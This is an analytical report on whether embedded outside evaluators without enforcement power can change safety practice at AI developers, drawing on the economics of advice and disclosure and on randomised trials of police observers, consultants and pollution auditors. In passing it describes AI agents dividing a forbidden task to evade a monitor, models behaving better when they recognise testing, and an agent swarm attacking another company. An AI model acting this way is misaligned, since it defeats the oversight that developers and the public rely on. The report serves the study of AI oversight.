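# Can advisers without enforcement powers change safety practice at AI developers, and how many of them are needed?

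## What it means to advise without power, and what AI developers have promised

In embedded evaluation, staff of an outside body work inside an AI company and assess the safety of its models and how it manages their risks. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that train the most capable AI models, promised to let such evaluators in, and by mid-November both had begun to do so in some form. The evaluators can examine systems, talk to staff, recommend changes and, within limits, publish what they find, but they cannot order the company to do anything.

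Suppose an outside evaluator working inside an AI developer finds a serious flaw in the software that monitors the company's AI agents for misbehaviour. The software misses agents that split a forbidden task among themselves, and a new model is due out in two weeks. The company may postpone the release and repair the monitor, patch only the cases she found, dispute her analysis, or accept it and still release on schedule. No law obliges the company to have her there. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers engage outside evaluators but does not require it. If the company does nothing, she can rely only on her report, from which the company may remove material, and on how its readers react. This report examines how often that is enough to change what a company does, how many evaluators it takes, and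 what access they need.

### Developers, evaluations and evaluators

A frontier AI developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model first learns from a very large body of text and code. Further training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, turns it into an assistant or an agent that can act on a computer. The developer tests the model, adds safeguards and sells access to it, often after its own staff have used it for some time.

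According to NPR, researchers running a safety evaluation typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse how it responds. Some evaluations measure what a model can do in areas such as hacking or biology. Others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for, and some examine the company's safety procedures instead of the model. After a worrying result, the developer may make the model refuse certain requests, disclose the behaviour, or postpone a release.

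Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models that were finished or nearly so. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. A typical case is the assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026). OpenAI let METR query the final model and a "railfree" version remotely, gave it access to the raw reasoning text the model produces before answering, and answered a questionnaire in writing. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

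An embedded evaluator starts earlier and sees more. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), access comparable to an employee's should let the evaluator watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. Timing is probably a large part of the benefit, since a flaw found during training is easier to fix than one found a week before launch.

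There is also a technical reason to want people inside AI developers. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an open statement quoted by NPR that evaluators are losing the ability to assess models that believe someone is watching. Records of what a model did during training and ordinary internal use can partly address this problem, but outside testers who can only send questions do not have them. Even with access, the science of testing remains weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test.

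### The promises of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, two months after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X the same day that the idea was great and "we will do the same" (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development*, 2026). On 18 September Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, is to lead the work. On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. It included a pledge to work with an independent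 external auditor or evaluator but did not specify how the reviews should run (Reuters, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had employee-level access (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff it calls "embedded assessors".

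People already disagree about whether OpenAI's agreements honour Altman's pledge. Several safety researchers said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access is much narrower than an employee's. The blogger thezvi agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

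### Mandates and tasks

Enforcement power is the legal or contractual ability to order a change, stop an activity or impose a penalty. Useful terms for describing advisers without this power come from the missions that states send abroad to help another country's police, courts or army. Officers on a mission with an executive mandate may act in place of the host institution, for example by investigating crimes, arresting suspects or sitting as judges. Under a non-executive mandate, they may observe, train and advise, but the host makes every decision. A foreign detective on such a mission can tell a local colleague that he is about to arrest the wrong man, but the colleague decides whether to go ahead.

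Non-executive missions monitor, mentor and advise. Monitoring means watching performance, as when an adviser sits in on police interviews and records how many suspects saw a lawyer. Mentoring means coaching individuals. An adviser might spend a few months with a station commander, going over each week's patrol plan. Advising aims to change the institution, for example by recommending that the ministry set up a unit to investigate complaints against officers.

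Embedded evaluators have non-executive mandates in this sense. Anthropic said that even with evaluators present, the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". So far, developers have mostly asked evaluators to monitor. Amodei asked them to verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models and training processes are aligned, meaning that they produce systems that act as their developers intend. METR's first assignment under the November agreement with OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's existing tests may have missed. Goodfire's role is closer to advising. It studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who are supposed to use its findings to improve safety. Nobody has announced anything that resembles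 mentoring, although it may happen informally wherever evaluators and engineers share an office.

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent because some regulators place supervisors inside banks alongside the employees. The comparison holds for access but not for power, because a bank supervisor reports to an authority that can order the bank to change course and penalise it for refusing. METR has no such authority behind it, so even if its staff do almost the same daily work as bank supervisors, an AI developer lacks a reason to listen that a bank has.

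### Power, access, publication and independence

Arguments about embedded evaluation often conflate four things: the power to give orders, access to information, freedom to publish, and independent funding. A company can grant a body any one of these without granting the others.

Those with power over an AI developer may lack inside knowledge of it or independence from it. A court can impose changes on a company on the evidence the parties bring, without having worked inside it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control". A judge in such a case would start out knowing far less about OpenAI's systems than an embedded evaluator learns in a month. A company's managers can stop a release immediately, but they are on its payroll and have strong commercial reasons to keep their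 worries private.

Evaluators often get access without the freedom to publish. METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and began its account by noting that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. A contract seen by Reuters, of a kind developers already use with evaluators, can bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Reuters reported that Anthropic is developing three tiers that set access and publication rights separately. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Those in the highest tier get employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the middle tier's. Anthropic can still require redactions in the upper two tiers, but evaluators may challenge them in public.

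An adviser can also be free to publish but have little to publish about, like any critic with a website and an ordinary customer account. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, came close to this position when it assessed OpenAI's Astra model before release. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio got four, according to NPR, and narrowed its assessment. SecureBio disclosed this and noted that, according to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The public learned more about the conditions of the test than about the model.

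Funding is the most visible part of independence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, though Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, as AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies. So Accenture is due to get employee-like access without being financially independent. A university group on a public grant may be financially independent of developers but have only the access any customer has.

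METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but it has other ties to them. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship" with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the developers. Critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some of these ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety and later on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will usually have come into contact with the companies during their careers. Over 100 AI researchers signed a letter on 18 September that asked for a more attainable kind of independence,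 in which AI developers neither own nor govern their evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and do not make their pay depend on what they find.

In the example of the faulty monitor, the evaluator's access determines whether she finds the flaw. Her freedom to publish determines whether anyone outside the company hears of it, and her independence affects whether they believe her. All three matter more to her than to a regulator, because nobody has offered her the power to order a repair.

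### What would count as success

An adviser without power succeeds when an institution changes its practice in a way it otherwise would not have, the change lasts, and it reduces risk. Publishing a report does not meet this test, since a company can read the report and change nothing. An accepted recommendation does not meet it either, because acceptance is only a statement of intent. A better measure is uptake, the share of recommendations that the institution carries out rather than merely accepts, but uptake can also mislead.

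If the company repairs its monitor, a count of recommendations carried out would include the repair as a success, even if the advice had little or no lasting effect on safety. The engineers may have already scheduled the repair for the following month, in which case the evaluator's advice only brought it forward by a few weeks. They may switch the repaired monitor off two models later because it slows the agents down. Or it may raise so many false alarms that staff stop reading them, which would leave the company no safer even though it had carried out the recommendation in full.

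The condition about what would otherwise have happened is the hardest to check. An institution that is free to choose among recommendations will find it easiest to adopt those it already meant to follow, so a high rate of uptake doesn't show that the advice changed anything. Uptake can also understate an adviser's effect. Engineers who know that an outsider will read the training records may take more care from the start, which could leave the evaluator with nothing to recommend. The best way to measure the effect is to compare similar institutions with and without advisers, ideally assigned at random. But there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, they chose their own evaluators, and the embedded arrangements are a few months old at most. For now, AI developers can provide individual cases, and broader comparisons have to come from other fields.

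The effect of advisers also depends on what governments would have done without them. NPR reported that the White House accord signalled there would be no regulation for the time being, and according to Reuters, AI companies present outside evaluators as a guardrail that need not slow development. If advisers replace a regulator that would otherwise have existed, they should be compared with what that regulator would have achieved, and an evaluator who gets one monitor repaired may still leave the public worse protected. If no regulator was coming, the same repair is a clear gain. People who disagree about the value of embedded evaluation often disagree about whether a regulator would otherwise have existed, and inspecting the evaluators' work cannot settle that question.

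## Why an institution might follow advice it is free to ignore

The evaluator who found the faulty monitor cannot order the company to repair it, but the company may do so anyway because she told it something it did not know. For example, its engineers may have tested the monitor only on agents working alone and never seen that agents could evade it by dividing a task. If the repair takes little time or money, the company may need no other reason to make it.

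Engineers may know about a safety gap but have no time to close it two weeks before a launch. Outside evaluators can do some of that work by writing the missing tests or sorting real alarms from false ones. Someone in the company may also have wanted the repair for months and kept losing the argument. An outside report gives that person a document to show the chief executive, who may take it more seriously than another memo from the same colleague.

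Advice can also work through people outside the company. If the advice is published, a developer can lose customers, recruits and political goodwill. A written warning can make later legal action more likely, since the company can no longer claim it didn't know about the problem. California's suit against OpenAI suggests that developers have to take courts seriously even where no regulator supervises them.

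### When a fix is worth its cost

A simple rule brings these routes together. The company makes a fix when

*B + pL + qS ≥ C*

Here *C* is the cost of the fix, including any delay, and *B* is the fix's benefit to the company itself. If the company does not act, *p* is the probability that its inaction becomes public, and *L* is the reputational loss if it does. *q* is the probability of a penalty for inaction, and *S* is the size of the penalty.

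Suppose that repairing the monitor costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to the company. There is no penalty for leaving it unrepaired, but bad publicity would cost the company $20 million. If the probability of publicity is 0.2, the expected reputational loss is $4 million. Avoiding that loss raises the value of the repair to $8 million, which is less than its cost, so the company leaves the monitor as it is. If the probability is 0.35, the expected loss is $7 million and the repair is worth $11 million, so the company makes it. The repair is worth more than it costs when the probability of publicity is above 0.3.

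At 0.2 the company is only 2 short, and any of the other routes could close the gap. If the evaluator shows that the monitor misses far more than the engineers believed, the company may raise its estimate of the benefit from 4 to 6. If her team does some of the work, the cost may fall from 10 to 8. A one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 20 would also close the gap, because the expected penalty is 2. Strengthening insiders works differently, because people within a company may disagree about what the repair is worth. The safety team may value it at 9 and the product team at 1, so the outcome depends on whose estimate the chief executive uses.

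Advice therefore has the most effect on decisions that are already close. If the fix were a six-month delay costing 40, the total would reach only 24 even if publicity were certain. An adviser without enforcement powers can't expect to win a change of that size unless the company would gain much more from it, or lose much more by refusing, than in this example.

Under this rule, publicity influences the company only to the extent that doing nothing makes bad publicity more likely. Suppose the evaluator's report would embarrass the company with probability 0.35 if it left the flaw alone, and with probability 0.25 even if it repaired it. The repair then saves only 0.1 × 20 = 2, the total is 6, and the company does nothing. The evaluator would have more influence if she gave the company time to make the repair and then reported that it had done so. Security researchers apply the same logic when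 they give a software company a deadline to repair a flaw before they publish it.

### Advice between parties who want different things

All this assumes that the company believes the adviser, but it may suspect her of exaggerating. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a better-informed sender advising a receiver whose decision affects them both. They showed that when the two want somewhat different things, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, even if she knows it exactly.

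MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* sets out a standard version of the model, in which the disagreement is a fixed amount. Suppose the severity of a flaw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the company wants its response to match, from doing nothing at 0 to postponing the release and rebuilding the monitor at 1. The evaluator bears none of the commercial cost and wants a response 0.1 larger. If the company believed her numbers, she would report a flaw of 0.5 as 0.6. The company would start subtracting 0.1, she would add more, and soon the company could learn nothing from her numbers.

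The adviser can credibly tell the company only whether the flaw is minor, below 0.3, or serious, above 0.3. The company responds to "minor" with 0.15 and to "serious" with 0.65, the middle of each range. She has no reason to lie about which range the flaw is in. If the flaw is exactly 0.3, she would like a response of 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so she is indifferent between them. If she wanted a response only 0.05 larger than the company wanted, she could credibly distinguish three levels of severity. If she wanted one at least 0.25 larger, nothing she said would convey any information.

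In this example "serious" covers everything from a moderate flaw to an emergency, and the company responds to both in the same way. An evaluator known for wanting much more caution than the company can therefore lose influence in the cases that worry her most. An evaluator who shares the company's priorities can describe a problem's severity more precisely and be believed, but she may also overlook the same risks the company does.

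The economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that the result applies to communication about a single dimension. An embedded evaluator can compare flaws, which should help her. Even a company that expects her to exaggerate everything may believe her about which of two flaws is worse, since she gains little by sending its engineers to the lesser one. It should also help that she can show the engineers the training records instead of asking them to trust her. The company can rely on evidence it can check even if it doesn't share her aims, which is probably the best argument for giving advisers good access.

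In theory, having to persuade can make an adviser more useful. Deimen and Szalay (2017) compared a decision-maker who takes advice from a biased expert with one who lets the expert decide. An expert who gets to decide learns whatever serves his own aims, while one who must persuade has a reason to learn what matters to the decision-maker, who would otherwise discount the advice. In some of their cases, the decision-maker does better by taking advice than by handing over the decision. An evaluator who has to convince engineers likewise has a reason to find out how false alarms affect them. But the model compares advice with giving up control altogether, so it doesn't show that advice works better alone than when backed by a possible fine.

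A company's own knowledge may make the advice it receives less informative. Moreno de Barreda extended Crawford and Sobel's model by giving the decision-maker some information of its own, and found that the expert may then report less precisely. In many settings both sides end up worse off. This could apply to AI developers, who know a great deal about their own systems.

### What readers infer from silence

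The threat of publicity depends on what readers infer from a report, including from what it omits. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and cannot lie, but he can be vague. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

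Economists call the process unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that a silent student has 2.9, the average of the rest. Everyone above 2.9 then wants to reveal theirs, which lowers the silent students' average to 2.45, and so on until nobody gains by hiding.

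If AI developers behaved like these students, an embedded evaluator would hardly need the right to publish, because companies would either disclose her findings themselves or have readers assume the worst. But unravelling requires demanding conditions. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight, including that disclosure costs nothing, sellers know their own quality, and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. In the experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the people who had to interpret their silence were not suspicious enough of it unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI evaluations get very little such feedback, because few reports appear and nobody reveals afterwards what was left out.

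Even perfectly rational readers may be unable to tell what silence means if they do not know whether there was anything to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) gave a theory of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm the business. If some managers have no news and cannot prove it, managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for them.

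A company can gain a great deal by withholding a poor safety result if readers can't tell whether it has a result at all. Suppose monitors at different companies have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and half the companies have no test result to publish. In equilibrium, companies with a result below about 41 withhold it, and readers treat every silent company as if it scored about 41, even one that scored 5. If only one company in ten lacked a result, readers would treat silence as a score of about 24, and fewer companies would withhold theirs. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that firms also withhold less when investors are more likely to be informed.

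An evaluator's report can leave its readers with the same uncertainty. If the report does not mention the monitor, the evaluator may have tested it and found nothing worth reporting, run out of time, or been refused the records by the company. She may also have found a serious flaw that the company removed from the report under its right to redact information before publication. Readers who cannot tell these cases apart will treat the omission as close to average news, which benefits a company with something to hide.

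Disclosure of limits is the evaluator's right to say publicly what the company refused her and how that weakened her conclusions. She can write that the company has test results for the monitor but would not show them to her, so she cannot say whether the monitor works. Readers can then distinguish this company from those that had nothing to show. In the example with scores, they would now expect a company that withholds its result to score about 21, the average of those below 41. A company at 35 would rather hand over its result, which lowers the average of the companies still withholding theirs, and unravelling starts again. Refusing now makes readers think less of the company, even though the evaluator has revealed nothing confidential.

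This works less well when a company has a good reason for secrecy, such as when details of a monitor could help an attacker evade it. If disclosure harms a company as much as losing 10 points on the same scale would, Smith's version of the model implies that companies below 20 will withhold their scores and that readers will treat silence as a score of 10. Companies with poor results can then use a genuine security concern as a reason to withhold them. An evaluator can make this harder by saying whether the missing material would have changed her overall conclusion, so a good test of the redaction terms in current AI agreements is whether they let her say so.

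### Penalties in the background

One influential theory implies that persuasion achieves less without the threat of a penalty. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should begin with persuasion and escalate only if it fails, since punishing first would antagonise firms that were willing to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite pictured the regulator's options as a pyramid. At the base, an inspector explains a problem and asks the firm to correct it. If the firm refuses, the regulator moves up to warnings, fines and criminal prosecution, and at the top it can take away the firm's licence. Most cases should end at the base because firms know they face these penalties if they refuse. A regulator that could only persuade would have no way to deal with firms that were unwilling to cooperate.

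In the decision rule, a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 30 adds 3. With publicity at 0.2, this raises the total from 8 to 11, so the company repairs the monitor. The regulator may never have to impose the penalty, and an observer might wrongly credit the repair to good advice alone.

The contrary view is that penalties make institutions hide problems from the people who could help solve them. An evaluator learns much from engineers, and they may stop talking to her if an honest answer could lead to a fine. Suppose their silence cuts the probability of publicity from 0.2 to 0.05 and the probability of the penalty from 0.1 to 0.02. The total falls to 5.6, lower than with no penalty. The company may also stop looking for problems itself. Dranove and Jin describe models in which firms gather less information if they must disclose whatever they find. For instance, a drug company might run fewer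 studies of side effects.

Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the evaluator relies on the staff's goodwill. If she can find the flaw in training records, a penalty gives the company a reason to repair it and little chance to hide it. If she would learn of it only from staff in casual conversation, a penalty may stop them from telling her. The reason for the penalty also matters. A fine for having a faulty monitor encourages concealment, but a fine for hiding one, or for leaving it unrepaired after a warning, gives the staff a reason to speak up early.

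### What can bend an adviser's judgement

An evaluator may also soften what she says to protect her income. Dranove and Jin give the example of bond-rating agencies. The company issuing a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it, so the agency has a reason to rate generously to win the next contract. An adviser who sells the same client other services has even more to lose. After the collapse of Enron, whose auditor Arthur Andersen also sold it consulting, American rules barred accounting firms from doing both for the same client. Accenture's separate business promoting Anthropic's tools raises a similar concern.

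Bias can arise even if every adviser is honest. Suppose three evaluators would score a company's safeguards at 40, 50 and 60, and the true score is 50. If the company can get an idea of their views in advance and hire the most favourable evaluator, the public sees 60. Dranove and Jin report a model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which such shopping biases published ratings even though each agency's estimates are unbiased. Having more evaluators to choose from can increase the bias.

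Whether an evaluator's reputation keeps her honest depends on who hires her. Smog inspectors in the United States can attract customers with a reputation for passing cars easily, so some local authorities anonymously send them test cars. If AI developers choose their evaluators, a reputation for leniency may attract more business than one for accuracy. Disclosing the conflict of interest may not help much. Dranove and Jin cite Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, who argued that readers warned of a bias still discount the advice too little, and that the adviser may feel freer to exaggerate after disclosing it.

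An evaluator that takes no money from developers, such as METR, still needs their permission to see the next model, so the hope of further access can influence it in much the same way as a fee.

An adviser who spends a year in a company's office will come to like some of the people whose work she assesses, and friendship is hard to regulate. She may accept their explanations too readily, or leave out a sentence that could get a colleague fired. But engineers will also tell her things they would not tell a stranger, so closeness makes her better at supplying knowledge, even though it makes her worse at threatening publicity. One possible answer is to have people who do not work in the office write the public conclusions.

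Ayres and Braithwaite offered a more ambitious remedy for regulators who grow too close to an industry. They would give public-interest groups the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations with firms, and the right to prosecute when the regulator does not. Embedded evaluators may get similar information, but nobody has offered them the right to prosecute. A more modest remedy is to stop firms from choosing and paying their own assessors, which researchers tried with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

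### What the evidence could show

Each route leads to a prediction that experience in other fields can test. If advisers succeed mainly by supplying knowledge, institutions should act on recommendations that are easy to carry out and address problems they had missed, even when nobody outside reads the report, and should ignore findings they already knew about. If advisers succeed mainly by adding capacity, more person-months (one person working full time for a month) should bring more change, and the change should fade once the advisers leave unless the institution replaces them.

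If advisers work by strengthening insiders who already want a change, the same recommendation should succeed under a minister or manager who supports it and stall when that person leaves. If institutions follow advice to protect their reputations, published advice should achieve more than confidential advice, especially where readers can see what the adviser was unable to examine. If they follow it because they fear legal action, it should achieve more where a regulator or court can act on it. But if institutions show their advisers fewer problems once penalties become possible, those who worry that penalties encourage concealment have the stronger argument.

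## Controlled experiments on observers, auditors and consultants

A police chief who asks for advisers may already intend to reform, so the force might have improved without them. Researchers can address this problem by choosing at random which police stations or factories get an adviser, since those with and without one should then be alike in other respects. Economists have run such trials with police, textile firms and polluting factories. The outsiders ranged from volunteers who could only watch to government inspectors who could penalise an employer.

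### Watching a police station

In 2005 the head of police in the Indian state of Rajasthan asked a group of economists to help find reforms that would make his force more effective and better liked. *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial that followed, which covered 162 police stations serving almost 8 million people. A senior officer in the force co-wrote the paper.

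The police had an incentive to turn victims away, because their superiors judged them by local crime rates and a crime counted only if the station registered it. When the researchers first sent people posing as victims to report petty crimes, officers were willing to register only 54% of the cases.

Senior officers drew on police commission reports to choose four reforms. One was to place community observers in the stations. Volunteers from a long list of local people were to take turns, two at a time, spending about three hours in the station during its busiest period. Their only task was to watch and learn how the police worked. They could not give orders, and advising was not part of their role. The other reforms were a freeze on transfers between stations, a weekly day off combined with a duty rota, and training.

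The researchers had sent decoy victims only to measure police behaviour, but when they noticed officers animatedly discussing the decoys, they began treating the visits as a fifth reform. After each visit, the police learned that the victim had been a decoy. Officers knew from the outset that such visits might happen and that their superiors would not hear the results.

A lottery decided which stations got which reforms, what share of each station's staff went for training, and the order in which the decoys visited. Every station with observers or a duty rota also had the freeze on transfers.

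| Reform | Who carried it out | What happened in practice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community observers | Station chiefs | Observers were present about 10% of the time they were due | No robust effect |
| Weekly day off and duty rota | Station chiefs | Constables got days off more often at first, but not by the final round of checks | No robust effect |
| Freeze on transfers | Police headquarters | 21% of staff left their station, against 32% in the control group | More satisfied victims and less fear of the police, but mostly not where a station also had a duty rota |
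| Training | Police academy and an outside firm | 88% of the officers selected attended | Victims' satisfaction 15 to 19 percentage points higher if all staff had training |
| Decoy visits | The researchers | 788 visits, almost all as planned | More cases registered, and politer officers |

The observers were so rarely present that they had little chance to change anything. Many stations nevertheless kept sign-in books with every observer session filled in, often in suspiciously similar handwriting. In the final survey, crime victims were much more satisfied in areas whose stations had observers, but the difference disappeared when the researchers also took account of how satisfied victims had been before the trial. The trial is therefore weak evidence of what a diligent observer could achieve, and better evidence of how easily an observer scheme can lapse when the people being observed have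 to run it.

Banerjee and colleagues blame the station chiefs. The observers, the rota and the transfer freeze all reduced the chiefs' authority, which gave them good reason to undermine the reforms, and the full support of the state's police leadership did not stop them. An embedded evaluator is paid to turn up, so she should at least be present. But she could meet the same resistance if the chief executive welcomes her and the managers who run training do not.

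The decoys had no more formal power than the observers, yet officers changed their behaviour. Stations in the control group registered 48% of cases at the first decoy visit, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that the rate was close to 75% after five visits. The exact size of the effect is doubtful, because their main regression estimates a gain of 21.5 percentage points for each earlier visit, which would take the rate past 100% after five visits. The direction is clearer, because the estimate barely changed when the researchers allowed for visits on which officers seemed to suspect a decoy.

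A station chief could neither refuse a decoy nor prepare for one. Officers may have responded to the decoys because they disliked being caught out in front of their colleagues, or because they did not believe the promise that their superiors would not be told. The trial cannot separate these explanations, but if the first is right, unannounced checks can work without any penalty.

Officers may also have learned to treat people who resembled decoys better, instead of improving their service to everyone. The researchers measured the effect mainly by sending more decoys, who were always men reporting minor crimes. Satisfaction among similar real victims also seemed to rise with each extra decoy visit, but 149 victims were too few to be sure. An AI developer could likewise learn to prepare for whatever its evaluators usually test.

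Training worked partly because senior officers could send constables to it without relying on the station chiefs. The three-day course in dealing with the public seems to have mattered most. Retired senior officers who graded case files saw no improvement in investigations, even though some officers had also had six days of investigation training. Training a quarter of a station's staff had almost no effect on victims' satisfaction, while training half raised it by about 20 percentage points. The trainers cost roughly $23,000 in all, and training was the only reform that the police kept and extended after the trial.

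Outside scrutiny can also make an institution worse at its main job. Banerjee and colleagues cite the economist Canice Prendergast, who argued that external oversight led the Los Angeles police to put much less effort into fighting crime. An officer who avoids difficult arrests gives an overseer little to criticise. This danger differs from the concealment that penalties may encourage, and it could arise even if the overseer could not punish anyone.

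### Consultants who stay to help

Unlike the observers in Rajasthan, the consultants in *Does Management Matter?* were there to give advice. They knew a great deal about the work and spent time inside the business. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues provided this management consulting free to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms. The sample was 17 firms in Mumbai, according to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, published by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. The consultants had no authority over the plants, and the owners could ignore their suggestions.

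Plants in both groups received a diagnosis of their management problems, but only the treatment group then received help fixing them. Plants that received only the diagnosis typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings or clearly defined responsibilities, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business support. In the plants that received help, defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, while output rose by 9.4%. Bloom and colleagues estimated that productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms had opened more plants.

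This is fairly good evidence that a report alone may achieve much less than a report followed by practical help. The consulting cost $20,000 for each plant that got only the diagnosis and $75,000 for each plant that also got help carrying out the advice, both at about half the consultants' normal rates. If the diagnosis cost the same in both groups, nearly three-quarters of the money spent on each plant in the second group paid for that help. An evaluator who finds a flaw in a monitor and then leaves is like the consultants who only diagnosed problems.

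The trial does not show whether the help worked by adding capacity or by supplying knowledge, because consultants who stay to set up a new system also keep explaining it. Bloom and colleagues think the firms had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. J-PAL calls the evidence for this speculative, but says managers had often never heard of the less common practices, such as daily factory meetings. They knew of simple ones, such as recording defects, but apparently did not believe these would raise profits.

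The changes raised the textile firms' annual profits by about $325,000 on average, so the owners had a strong financial reason to make them once they were convinced. A safety measure that mainly protects people outside the company has no such return. The trial is therefore better evidence about advice that would benefit the company, such as fixing a monitor so unreliable that it wastes engineers' time, than about advice to accept a costly delay to a release.

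A profitable change can fail if it hurts the staff who have to carry it out. Banerjee and colleagues mention research by David Atkin and others on football makers in Pakistan, where cutters and printers who stood to lose from a more productive technique blocked it. Owners and workers in the same firm wanted different things, much as senior officers and station chiefs did in Rajasthan. In such cases, practical help from outsiders may not be enough unless someone also changes the staff's incentives.

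### Auditors whom the plant does not choose

An adviser's report is useless to outsiders if the adviser has been persuaded to falsify it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory normally hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and recommends improvements. The report goes to the factory and to the state's pollution regulator. The auditor cannot order the factory to do anything, but the regulator can fine it or close it.

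Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. Plants in the control group reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

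About half the plants entered a different system, which combined several changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
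- In the second year, the fee varied with accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees for each audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. For fine particles in boiler smoke, they reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and nearly three-quarters of their readings fell just below it. When the independent engineers measured the same pollutant at the same plants, 59% of readings were above the limit.

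The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors. But some false reporting continued, and for particles, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

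The effect on pollution was smaller, and almost all of it was in water pollution. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary between plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance.

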